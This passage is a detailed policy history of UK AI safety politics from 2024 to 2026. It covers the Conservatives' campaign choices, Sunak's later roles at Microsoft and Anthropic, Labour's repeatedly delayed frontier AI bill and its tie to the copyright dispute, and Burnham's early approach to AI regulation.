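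The Conservatives' weak record on AI is a plausible reason why they didn't put it at the centre of their campaign. Like the argument about Labour, this is an inference. It is also hard to separate from low public concern about AI, because people rarely name an issue as important when the government's work on it has made no difference to them.

### A campaign for the core vote

The Conservatives were 18 points behind in the polls when the Politics.co.uk feature appeared in November 2023. A party that far behind may give up on most undecided voters and try to keep its remaining supporters. It would then campaign on subjects those supporters especially care about and spend little time on anything else, however much its leader cared about it.

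The polls fit this explanation. In June 2024, 47% of Conservative supporters told Ipsos that immigration was an important issue, against 18% of Labour supporters. Early in the campaign, people polled for YouGov's *While 2019 may have been the Brexit election* (2024) chose up to three issues from a list of 16 that would decide their vote. Conservative voters chose immigration most often (45%), followed by the economy (39%), while the public as a whole put the cost of living first. Among those who intended to vote for Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives that wanted much lower immigration, 82% chose immigration. The Conservatives therefore had reason to talk about immigration both to their own supporters and to the voters they were losing to Reform UK.

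Core-vote politics can also explain why the Conservatives campaigned on tax. Low salience cannot, because few people named tax as a national problem. Lower taxes are a traditional Conservative promise, and the party could use the subject to attack Labour. AI had no particular following among Conservative voters, and the party could not use it against Labour, which wanted tougher rules.

YouGov doubted that Sunak could win over Reform UK's voters, because 84% of the public thought the government was handling immigration badly. That is a good argument that the strategy was likely to fail, but it doesn't show that the party wasn't following it. The election result doesn't settle the matter either, because a party can lose heavily even if it chose its subjects for sensible reasons.

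This explanation accounts better for what the Conservatives emphasised than for what they left out. Sunak could easily have added a paragraph on AI to a speech about national security, a theme he had already chosen. It also doesn't explain why other parties neglected the subject, including Labour, which was far ahead and didn't need to defend a shrinking base. *Landslide Polling Predictions Leave Little Space for Digital Policy* (Hennings, 2024) described a campaign dominated by polls predicting a landslide, with little discussion of digital policy. Some of the silence may therefore have arisen because people talked more about the size of Labour's victory than about policy.

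No campaign strategist's account directly supports this explanation, but it fits the subjects the Conservatives chose to campaign on better than the others do. Together with the issue's low salience, it explains most of why they did not campaign on AI safety.

### Sunak's project rather than his party's

If AI safety was mainly a priority for Sunak and a few advisers, we would expect other Conservatives to have shown little interest in it and some to have resisted it. The work might also have slowed once he left office.

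The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then advised former ministers on new jobs, called Sunak "the driving force" behind the Bletchley summit in its *Advice Letter* (2025). The group around him was small enough for individuals to matter a great deal. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser who helped to create AISI and was a leading figure behind the summit, left a month after the election.

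This is also the only explanation with some support from Sunak's own testimony. He gave it in May 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of *Tools and Weapons*, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Sunak was by then an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. He recalled "a little bit of pushback internally" when he proposed the summit, and said he had answered, "I'm going to champion this". But the doubts he described were about whether Britain could organise one in six months. He compared them to a line from *Yes, Prime Minister*, a television comedy about civil servants, which suggests that he was thinking of officials more than of Conservative MPs. His recollection shows that he had to push for the summit, but not that his party opposed the policy.

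Other evidence suggests that some Conservatives were interested in AI safety. MPs had reportedly urged Sunak to hold an annual summit, and Clark's mostly Conservative committee had asked for legislation sooner than the government wanted. Donelan posted about AI far more often than Sunak did, although that was part of her job. The party's best-known dispute, over the invitation to China, was about who should attend the summit, not whether AI was dangerous.

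The work continued after Sunak's premiership, and he said on the podcast that he was pleased the next government had kept some members of the same team. That shows support among officials and Labour ministers, though it is weak evidence about Conservative enthusiasm.

A lack of interest within the party might explain why other Conservative candidates ignored AI safety, but it does not explain why Sunak did. He led the campaign, so if AI safety was his personal cause, he was the person best placed to raise it in speeches and interviews. He must have had some other reason for leaving it out, such as the need to hold the core vote.

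### Sunak's later account and his jobs with AI companies

Sunak's work for AI companies matters when weighing what he has said since leaving office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) sent its advice on his post as a senior adviser to Microsoft in October 2025, and the role became public later that month. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* reported that his jobs at the two companies were part-time and that he would donate his Microsoft salary to charity. He told the committee that his pay from Anthropic would go to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife.

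The committee found no sign that Sunak had made decisions in office in the hope of working for Anthropic. He had met the company once, at the May 2023 meeting with the heads of three AI laboratories, and said that it had approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. But the committee noted that policies he had introduced could be seen as benefiting such a company. It barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic until July 2026, two years after he left office, and limited his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics.

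Gill mentioned a suggestion in November 2023 that Sunak might look for a role in Silicon Valley if he lost. Even if Sunak was already considering this, it would not explain his silence during the campaign, because the AI companies had supported the summit and he could have praised it to voters without offending those companies. The jobs he took are a better reason to be cautious about his later views on regulation, since his employers have a direct interest in the rules.

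On the podcast, Sunak traced the summit to that May 2023 meeting. He said the company heads had told him that progress was surprising even them and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. The next morning he told his staff, "We need to do something about this." His account fits the sequence of events in 2023, but he gave it three years later, as an adviser to one of the companies at that meeting.

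Sunak may also have kept AI out of the election on purpose, to stop it becoming a partisan issue. Discussing American politics, he said that AI policy could often keep support from both parties if it stayed within national security, but that it became partisan when people added social questions. He did not say that he had deliberately kept AI out of the campaign, and in 2024 he was willing to campaign on security in general.

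His view of regulation has changed more clearly. In November 2025 he told a Bloomberg columnist that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were cooperating with the testers in London (Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). By May 2026 Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Sunak still defended his decision not to pass a law while in office, but now said that "we probably can't just have an ad hoc approach to this anymore". At a minimum, he wanted a threshold to determine which companies were covered, and a requirement that those companies submit their most advanced models to an independent expert body, preferably one linked to government. He did not say whether this requirement should be a legal duty, but it brought him much closer to Labour, which had promised in February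 2024 to make safety testing compulsory.

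## Labour's promised AI bill, July 2024 to May 2026

Labour won the election with a pledge of binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models. Over the next 22 months its ministers promised first a narrow bill and then a much wider one, but introduced neither. They did not announce that they had dropped the pledge, so their reasons can only be inferred from the order of events, ministers' remarks and unnamed sources in the press. The government's wish for growth seems to have kept the bill small from the start, Donald Trump's return to the White House probably stalled it early in 2025, and a dispute about copyright then seems to have led ministers to widen it.

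### The King's Speech of July 2024

On 17 July 2024 King Charles told Parliament that the new government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on the developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the name of a bill in square brackets after most of the promises, but not after the sentence on AI. The 104 pages of official background notes mentioned AI only twice. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *The Kings Speech some surprising implications for Data Privacy and Cyber*, neither mention pointed to a specific bill.

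Osborne Clarke's *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?* said the press had speculated just before the speech that it would probably include an AI bill. Euronews (2024) described widespread predictions of a law similar to the European Union's AI Act. A law of that kind was never likely. Labour's pledge covered a few developers, and Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* pointed out that the EU's law is far broader.

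Some reports claimed that ministers had removed a bill at the last moment. The public record doesn't show whether they did. Journalists expected a bill and the speech didn't contain one, but that would also have happened if their sources were wrong or officials hadn't finished a draft.

The Stack's *King's Speech* reported that the Conservatives, now in opposition, attacked a "mystery bill that creates months of uncertainty" and said Britain would lose jobs and investment as a result. The criticism of the wording was fair, because a company could not tell from the speech whether the law would cover it, what it would have to do or when. But the Conservatives had left much the same uncertainty when they promised an update on new duties for developers and then called an election.

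### What the narrow bill would have done

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, gave the fullest official account of the bill on 3 December 2024, when the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked him what its main parts would be (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He said he would put the existing voluntary code on a statutory footing and make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. He wanted it to have long-term objectives set in law, so that no minister, himself included, could play games with it.

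Kyle sought to reassure the companies, saying that he was "not changing the voluntary code itself" and that the level of regulation would stay the same. Hersey (2024), in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*, reported this as a promise that developers would face no tougher conditions on safety testing.

That promise would have been hard to keep, because there was no single code to turn into law. Kyle's department later corrected the transcript to say that he meant the voluntary commitments from the AI safety summits. Those commitments largely let companies decide which models to cover, when to test them and what limits to set on risk. A law would have had to fill these gaps, and courts, rather than each company, would then have decided what the wording meant.

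It is also unclear whether the bill would have solved AISI's main problem, which was access to unreleased models. TechMarketView (2025) and Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* both reported that the bill would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. But both accounts date from June 2025, after ministers had changed their plans. Tech Monitor took its account from The Guardian, and TechMarketView's is similar enough that it may well have come from the same report.

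Official statements were more ambiguous. In January 2025 the government replied to the report that Greg Clark's committee had published during the election campaign. The reply promised binding rules for the leading developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But it also said, in a passage that the law firm Wiggin quotes, that a statutory footing would strengthen AISI's "role leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". The two statements are consistent if the law would have required companies to test their own models and report the results, while AISI still needed their agreement to get access. Kyle had proposed roughly that in opposition, and it would have been a much weaker law than the one the newspapers described.

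| | What ministers said | What the press reported in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies covered** | The "handful" developing the most powerful systems | Developers of large language models such as ChatGPT |
| **Safety commitments** | The summit commitments would become law without becoming stricter | A short bill on the risks of increasingly powerful models |
| **Testing by AISI** | AISI would lead "voluntary collaboration" from a statutory footing | Companies would have to submit models for testing |
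| **AISI's status** | An arm's-length body with objectives in law | No further detail |
| **Fines, or power to stop a release** | None announced | No further detail |

Gardner also worried about what happens once a model is in use. Kyle replied that AISI should focus entirely on safety before release, and that existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields after that. Gardner warned that regulators could miss problems that no single one of them covers. In healthcare, for example, one regulator approves a product and another inspects the services that use it.

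Her concern applies to frontier models too, since users often find ways round a model's safeguards only after its release. In its written reply a month later, the government said AISI was still negotiating access for testing both before and after release, a position closer to her view than to Kyle's.

### The promise to legislate in 2025

In a written answer on 14 October 2024, Feryal Clark, the junior minister for AI, said that a "full public consultation" would begin "shortly". According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the consultation would include industry, academics, civil society and the public, and ministers would then put proposals to Parliament.

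On 6 November Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the law would follow in the next year. He said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", but that it should be legally binding for the leading developers. Reports differed on the deadline. Stephenson Harwood understood him to mean within 12 months. Tech Monitor wrote that he would present the bill in the current session of Parliament, which lasted until spring 2026. The Financial Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, reported that he would present it in the current parliament, which could run until 2029. By May 2026 ministers had missed the first two deadlines, and the third was still open.

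Computing reported that Kyle also told technology firms the law would not become a "Christmas tree bill", politicians' term for a bill to which everyone adds extra measures of their own.

The government's January reply to the committee again promised a consultation "shortly". On 3 February 2025 a ministerial written statement, reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament, still described "highly targeted legislation" that would build on the commitments made at Seoul. Official policy had therefore not changed by the first week of February, so factors already present in the autumn of 2024 cannot on their own explain why the plan changed in the spring of 2025.

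### Growth and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The first of Labour's five "missions" was to achieve the highest sustained economic growth in the G7. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, suggests that ministers may have held back from an early bill because they feared losing foreign investment, particularly from the United States. Kyle said he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the British state did, and that ministers should show some humility and treat them with the "statecraft" they normally reserved for other countries.

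A lot of money was at stake. Kyle told the committee in December that investors had committed £63 billion at the government's investment summit, £24.3 billion of it directly related to AI. Ministers also had few other ways to improve public services. As Ritchie and colleagues explain, Labour had promised not to raise taxes on working people and had committed to borrowing rules, and earlier governments had already made the easier savings. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, estimated that AI could save the public sector up to £40 billion a year.

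In October 2024 the government opened a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up the approval of new products. In January 2025 it replaced the head of the competition regulator, whose plans to promote growth had seemed inadequate to ministers. That month it also published its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by Sunak's former adviser Matt Clifford. Clifford proposed more computing infrastructure, better training and faster adoption of AI, with continued support for AISI. Ministers accepted almost all the recommendations. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Keir Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". Introducing the plan, he also wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate", close to what Sunak had said at the Royal Society.

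But the Action Plan did not cancel the bill. A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan* noted that the plan came with a promise to consult in spring 2025 on the most powerful models. Growth was already the government's priority when Kyle promised a law in November, so it does not explain why the bill then slipped, though it explains well why he wanted the bill to be short and kept telling companies that it would change little.

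Ritchie and colleagues also doubt that a law on frontier AI would do much economic harm. They expect most of the gains to come from businesses and public services using AI, and the law would not apply to those users. This is probably right about the economy as a whole, but it would have been less reassuring to a minister trying to persuade the few developers covered by the law to expand in Britain.

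### Washington, Paris and the institute's new name

Kyle made his November promise the day after Trump won the American presidential election, so the result did not immediately change the plan. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI that day. The order had required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the US government. Before the revocation, a British law could have imposed requirements on American companies similar to those they already faced at home, but afterwards the same law would have required more of them than their own government did.

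By early March 2025, the bill's future was uncertain. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), drawing on The Guardian, said that the bill would not reach Parliament until the summer "if at all", although it had originally been expected by the end of 2024. In June, Tech Monitor also attributed the delay to alignment with the US, adding that ministers wanted to avoid rules that might deter AI companies from expanding in Britain.

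Both accounts depend on The Guardian's sources, so they don't confirm each other. Still, the timing fits, because the government was promising a bill on 3 February and reportedly delaying it a month later, and the main change in between was in relations with Washington. This is the most likely explanation for the early 2025 delay, though the evidence is much weaker than a minister's public statement would be.

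People often cite two other events of that February as evidence that Britain was following Trump. The first was the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to Bletchley and Seoul, where on 11 February Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. The British government said the text did not explain clearly enough how global governance would work in practice and did not deal adequately with national security. A government can hold that view and still want a law on frontier AI, and many safety researchers also thought the declaration was weak. The refusal shows that Britain was willing to side with Washington against France and most of the EU, but it is weak evidence about the bill.

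Three days later the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not focus on freedom of speech. Ritchie and colleagues judge that the institute's fundamental objectives did not change, but suggest that ministers may have wanted to match the language of their American allies. "AI safety" had become a liability in Washington. Kara Frederick, who later became an adviser to Trump, said the term was "radioactive in some very conservative circles".

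Britain's institute changed its name before its American counterpart, which dropped "safety" only in June, so Britain was not simply copying the Americans. The new name also gave ministers no reason to drop the narrow bill. If anything, a law about testing whether models could help with weapons and cyber-attacks suited an institute with "security" in its name.

### Copyright and the comprehensive bill

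Much of the material developers use to train their models is under copyright. Writers and musicians want to know whether a company has used their work, and to be paid if it has. AI companies want to train on this material freely, or at least to know what they are allowed to do.

Feryal Clark had already conflated copyright with the AI bill in September 2024. Taylor Wessing's *New UK government, new AI legislation* (2024) reports that she told the Labour conference she was bringing forward legislation to clarify the use of copyrighted material. She later said she had meant a series of round-table meetings. That winter the government consulted on copyright and AI, and said it preferred to let companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out.

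The consultation overlapped with the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered matters such as digital identity and the sharing of health records. The bill would not have created the opt-out, although some reports said it would, and Kyle pointed out that it had nothing to do with AI or copyright. But it was a government bill on a related subject and was already going through Parliament, so peers led by Baroness Kidron, a film director, tried to add a clause making AI companies disclose which works they had used. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush supported the wider campaign. The Commons removed the clause and the Lords put new versions back in.

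On 22 May 2025 Kyle tried to end the dispute. He said in the debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), that he regretted the timing of the consultation and that he had seemed to take sides by naming a preferred option. He had once believed that an opt-out could bring the two industries together, but now accepted that it could not. He announced working groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards, and promised that "a comprehensive set of legislative measures" would follow.

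MPs from several parties wanted ministers to act sooner. Polly Billington, a Labour MP, asked why ministers would not at least take reserve powers to require transparency in case the voluntary approach failed. Kyle answered that the Lords amendment contained no enforcement powers and left so much to the technology secretary that his successors could use it in completely different ways. John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, replied that more working groups would mean several more years without a law, while AI companies were already ignoring the instructions website owners post to keep out automated collection programs.

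Kyle's objections to the amendment were reasonable. But his argument for waiting was almost the opposite of what he had told the committee in December, when he defended a short bill on frontier AI by saying that a law that tried to cover everything would get bogged down. He now argued that Parliament should reject a short measure on copyright and wait for one that covered everything.

TechMarketView reported on 9 June that Kyle intended to introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next session, covering both safety and copyright, and had given up the plan for a quick, narrow one. A government source quoted by Tech Monitor said that ministers could "use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright". The next King's Speech might not come until May 2026, which was about the earliest that ministers could announce the bill. If it then took a year to pass, which was Donelan's estimate for an average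 bill, it would not become law until 2027. TechMarketView, however, said that the delay could push implementation back to May 2026.

On 10 June the Lords were asking for a draft bill on copyright and AI. Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* records that Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection, rejected their amendment and offered other changes. Complete Music Update (2025) reported his assurance that separate AI legislation would deal with copyright and transparency. The Houses agreed on the data bill the next day. The government had to publish an economic impact assessment within nine months of the Act's passage, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025), but it had no duty to publish a bill.

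Copyright is the best-documented cause of the delay, because Kyle explained his change of mind to the Commons. But it came too late to explain why the bill had already slipped by March. Parliament could have required companies to let AISI test their models without first settling how musicians should be paid. Under the new plan, however, the testing had to wait for a copyright agreement that two governments had failed to reach.

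### Liz Kendall and the missing consultation

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, when the promised bill still had no draft. In October she proposed an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could try out AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. The plan was meant to get more people to use AI and would not have placed any duty on the developers of frontier models.

The consultation on frontier AI never appeared. Ministers had said in October 2024 and January 2025 that it would begin "shortly", and had then named spring 2025. The government did hold a consultation on copyright, which was stormy. It embarrassed Kyle, but he learned from it, before putting his preferred option in a bill, that the option would not work.

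The frontier AI bill had no such test. In a consultation paper, ministers would have had to say which models the law covered, how long AISI could take over its tests and what would happen if a company refused. Developers could then have objected to particular proposals and researchers pointed out gaps. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warned that there was no consensus on which risks were most urgent or how best to evaluate future systems. That is a good reason to consult early, but it might also have made a consultation paper difficult to write.

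### Lord Holmes's bill and pressure from Parliament

For most of this period the only AI bill before Parliament came from a Conservative peer, Lord Holmes of Richmond. He first introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 as a private member's bill, meaning one from a member who is not a minister. Such bills get little parliamentary time and seldom become law without government support. The Lords debated the bill's principle in March 2024, and it lapsed with the election.

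Holmes wanted a new AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Birketts' *A crucial asymmetric bet* compared this with Clifford's Action Plan, which suggested that ministers consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" to promote innovation. Holmes and Clifford both recognised that regulators working separately could struggle with AI, but Clifford was worried that they might hold up innovation rather than leave gaps.

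Holmes reintroduced the bill in March 2025, as reports of the government's delay were appearing. It was mainly about regulation across the whole economy, so it was no substitute for the frontier AI bill, but it gave peers a text to discuss. It fell again when the session ended.

Outside pressure grew too. By December 2025, four months after the open letter to Google DeepMind, the campaign group ControlAI had the support of more than 100 MPs and peers for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which Tech Monitor cited, 88% of people thought the government should have the power to halt AI products that pose severe risks, a power missing from the bill Kyle described to MPs.

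The copyright campaign achieved more in a few weeks than the safety campaign did in two years. It had famous supporters, an industry whose income was at stake, and a government bill to amend. Ministers needed that bill passed, so they had to offer the Lords something. Safety campaigners had no such bill, so they could not use a vote to test a minister's assurance that legislation was coming.

### The arguments over waiting

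There is a respectable case for delay, though Labour ministers rarely set it out in full. Voluntary testing had improved much since the spring of 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but when AISI got access to a model its staff were "just instantly running large-scale tests". AISI had built its relationships with companies through trust, and a company that must hand over a model by law may hand over only what the law requires.

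Britain also has limited power over companies based elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues, who support regulation, acknowledge that a developer might leave the British market rather than accept a requirement it didn't already meet. The EU market is large enough that companies will change their products everywhere to suit its rules, but the British market probably isn't. A strict British law could therefore deprive people in Britain of useful models while leaving the danger almost unchanged, since a model released elsewhere can still help someone attack a British hospital's computers.

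Finally, a law could quickly become outdated, as Sunak's ministers had argued. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that a law could cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). But newer "reasoning" models improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. A bill drafted in autumn 2024 might have needed changing before it came into force.

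These arguments are strong against a detailed technical law that applied only in Britain, but much weaker against the bill Kyle described. Companies had already made the commitments he wanted to put into law, and he had promised not to make them stricter, so a company that meant to keep its word had little reason to leave. If making the commitments binding would have driven companies away, ministers should have worried about relying on the voluntary version.

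Ritchie and colleagues propose dealing with uncertainty similarly. Parliament would set general duties for companies to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft and give regulators and users relevant information. A specialist regulator could then change the detailed rules and thresholds as the technology developed. They also answer the common objection that governments should regulate only the uses of AI by pointing out that medicines and aircraft already have rules for the manufacturer as well as the user.

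They add that a serious accident could damage the industry more than regulation would, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did to American nuclear power. The comparison shows that safety rules can serve growth, but not that Kyle's modest bill would have prevented such an accident.

The delay was also bad for business. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had warned in 2024 that moving too slowly could harm innovation by leaving companies unsure of the rules. The Conservatives made a similar point when they complained about a "mystery bill". A company planning to invest in Britain could have adapted to a short law or to a clear decision not to legislate, but for almost two years it had neither.

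Waiting is easiest to defend if a government uses the time to work out what the law should say. AISI was learning about the models, but ministers did not publish the consultation that would have turned its findings into proposals. By the summer of 2025 they had also tied the bill to a second problem that was at least as hard. On the evidence available, the narrow bill was the better choice, and the arguments for delay do not show that the narrow bill would have done much harm.

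### The Conservatives in opposition

In July 2024 the Conservatives objected to a possible AI law because it might drive away investment. By May 2025 several Conservative MPs were criticising Labour for not having legislated on AI and copyright. Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the culture committee, told Kyle that existing law clearly prohibited commercial training on British copyrighted work, and that a future bill would come too late for people whose livelihoods depended on enforcing that law. Joe Robertson, another Conservative, said that Kyle was offering certainty only to large technology companies.

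This was not necessarily a contradiction, because a party can want both light regulation of a new technology and firm protection of property. Not every Conservative shared the party's hostility to an AI law, as Lord Holmes's bill shows. Others approved of Labour's general direction. George Freeman, a former science minister, welcomed the "continuity of mission" when Kyle appeared before the committee in December 2024, though he was talking about growth and research rather than AI safety.

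None of this put much pressure on ministers to produce the frontier AI bill. Sunak, the Conservatives' best-known authority on the subject, still opposed regulation in November 2025.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

The King opened the next session of Parliament on 13 May 2026. Kyle had promised his comprehensive bill for that occasion, but it was not among the 37 bills announced. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no mention of plans for further regulation of AI, including on copyright. In 2024, the King had at least mentioned "appropriate legislation". In *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, called the absence conspicuous after Labour's repeated commitments and observed that the government had spread its digital policy across many bills.

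One of these, the Regulating for Growth Bill, did concern AI. It would give a statutory footing to regulatory sandboxes, in which a business can test a new product for a limited time while a regulator relaxes some of the existing rules and monitors the results. A hospital supplier, for example, might test a diagnostic tool before the ordinary rules have been updated to cover it. Sandboxes can also help regulators, who often lack technical expertise and can learn from seeing a system in use. Lord Holmes had included sandboxes in his own bill.

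A sandbox is for businesses that want relief from rules, but developers of frontier models faced hardly any. A sandbox would also not help AISI see models before release. Nothing in the speech suggested that ministers would add an AI bill later in the session, and Starmer left office ten weeks after the speech.

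## AI safety under Andy Burnham, July to December 2026

Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026. Burnham succeeded him four weeks later and at first said little about AI. By 30 November he was warning MPs that AI might advance faster than people could control it. He also promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20. Between July and the end of November, his government set up a taskforce and a Cabinet committee and allocated new money to testing and cyber defence, but by 4 December it had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

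### A low priority in July

While Burnham was preparing for office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* reported that he and his team were not ignoring AI but didn't see it as a priority in itself. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), published a week before he took over, suggested that he might be less vocal about technology than Starmer. The programme he then set out centred on "rewiring the state" and giving more power to local areas, according to the House of Lords Library (2026).

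Burnham's first AI initiative was the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, which was mainly meant to use AI to improve public services and raise growth. The government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, cited the Covid vaccines taskforce as a model. Sunak had used the same model in April 2023 for a taskforce with much the same purpose, and within two months he had turned that taskforce towards safety.

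Burnham's other early decision, to put an AI minister in the cabinet, mattered more for safety. He later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to do it and was now "extremely relieved" that he had, LBC reported in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He credited Kanishka Narayan, the minister he appointed, with greatly improving the government's understanding of AI in a few months.

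Calls for a law continued outside government. In August, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* repeated an argument from his history of British AI regulation. If engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing and still wanted to sell it, he wrote, governments would regulate its design as well as its use. The comparison is imperfect because aircraft engineers can base the odds on tests and past crashes, whereas AI developers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are personal judgements. But Ritchie's argument does not depend on those estimates being right, because he objects to companies continuing with something that they themselves believe might end civilisation.

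### Warnings in September

The government's AI policy update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. Two days later, AI safety came up at Prime Minister's Questions, MPs' weekly session with the prime minister. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

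The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He invited MPs of all parties to join the discussion.

Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, calling for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. He said he was not asking for a ban on innovation. In 2023 he had urged Sunak to offer to host an international AI agency.

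On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a law would be much broader than the one Labour promised in 2024, and closer to the wide bill Peter Kyle had planned. The government replied on 20 November but had still not introduced a bill.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, also asked about the government's plans. Narayan replied on 23 September, denying that he had written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before and saying that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). This left a law possible but did not commit the government to one, and it was less firm than Labour's wording in the King's Speech of July 2024.

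Burnham was more definite about diplomacy. He told the United Nations on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards, the Lithuanian news site diena.lt reported in *Andy Burnhamas*. He also announced a defence partnership with the United States. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* said it was meant to speed up the delivery of military AI that both countries could use, so it was not an agreement on testing frontier models.

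His tone was still far from the one he took in November. On the way to New York he stressed what he had in common with Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". Burnham said both men wanted a balance and that he did not want to become "a doom-monger", according to Eastern Eye's *Burnham eyes UK leadership on AI ahead of first Trump meeting*. He thought Britain could be an "honest broker" because it had close ties with Washington, an improving relationship with the EU and decent relations with China and India.

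### AISI's access and money

The report about Anthropic raised the same problem as in early 2024, when AISI had struggled to get access to models before their release. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before, ahead of its public release. Voluntary testing was therefore working with OpenAI but apparently failing with Anthropic.

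The American government may have been part of the problem. Before Burnham took office, the Trump administration alarmed experts in other countries by cutting off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. The withheld model also prompted reports of an American block on AISI. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This suggests that any block had ended, although the announcement didn't name the models or explain the delay.

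A block of this kind complicates the case for a British law. Parliament could require Anthropic to submit its models to AISI as a condition of selling them in Britain. But if the American government forbade the company to hand a model over, the company would have to break one country's rules or leave the British market. Britain would need an agreement with that government as well as a law. A law would still help when a company holds back a model for its own reasons.

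AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Narayan said it now had more than a hundred technical experts, and the Cabinet Office called it the best-funded body of its kind in the world.

AISI's exact budget is harder to establish. In November the government put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street said this came on top of £200 million at the last spending review, but did not say how much of either sum was for AISI. The £200 million can't simply be AISI's settlement, because Osborne Clarke had put that at £240 million. The new money is probably good news for AISI, but describing it as a £500 million budget for testing models repeats the kind of mistake that produced the £700 million figure for AISI's original funding.

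### Narayan's case against a quick bill

That autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He also argued that copyright law already barred the development in question. If training on copyrighted work without permission is illegal in Britain, a company can't lawfully build a frontier model there without licences.

The first part of that argument has some support. Earlier in 2026 Starmer's government had concluded that several stages of developing and deploying a model were likely to infringe copyright if done in Britain without permission. But Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026) says the main developers tend to train their models in countries whose copyright rules may be more permissive. It is still unclear whether bringing a model trained abroad into Britain infringes copyright, and the firm did not expect the Court of Appeal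 to rule on this until 2027.

Even a favourable ruling would do little for safety. A company that paid for every book and song in its training data could still build a model that helped people carry out cyber-attacks, and copyright law would not require it to let AISI test that model. Copyright owners could also license their work without considering safety.

Narayan gave a fuller account of his approach at Imperial College London on 12 October. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compared AI with the early factories. Parliament's laws to protect children working in mills achieved little, he said, until the government created an inspectorate of four people in 1833. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws. Ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" but not "look to law alone".

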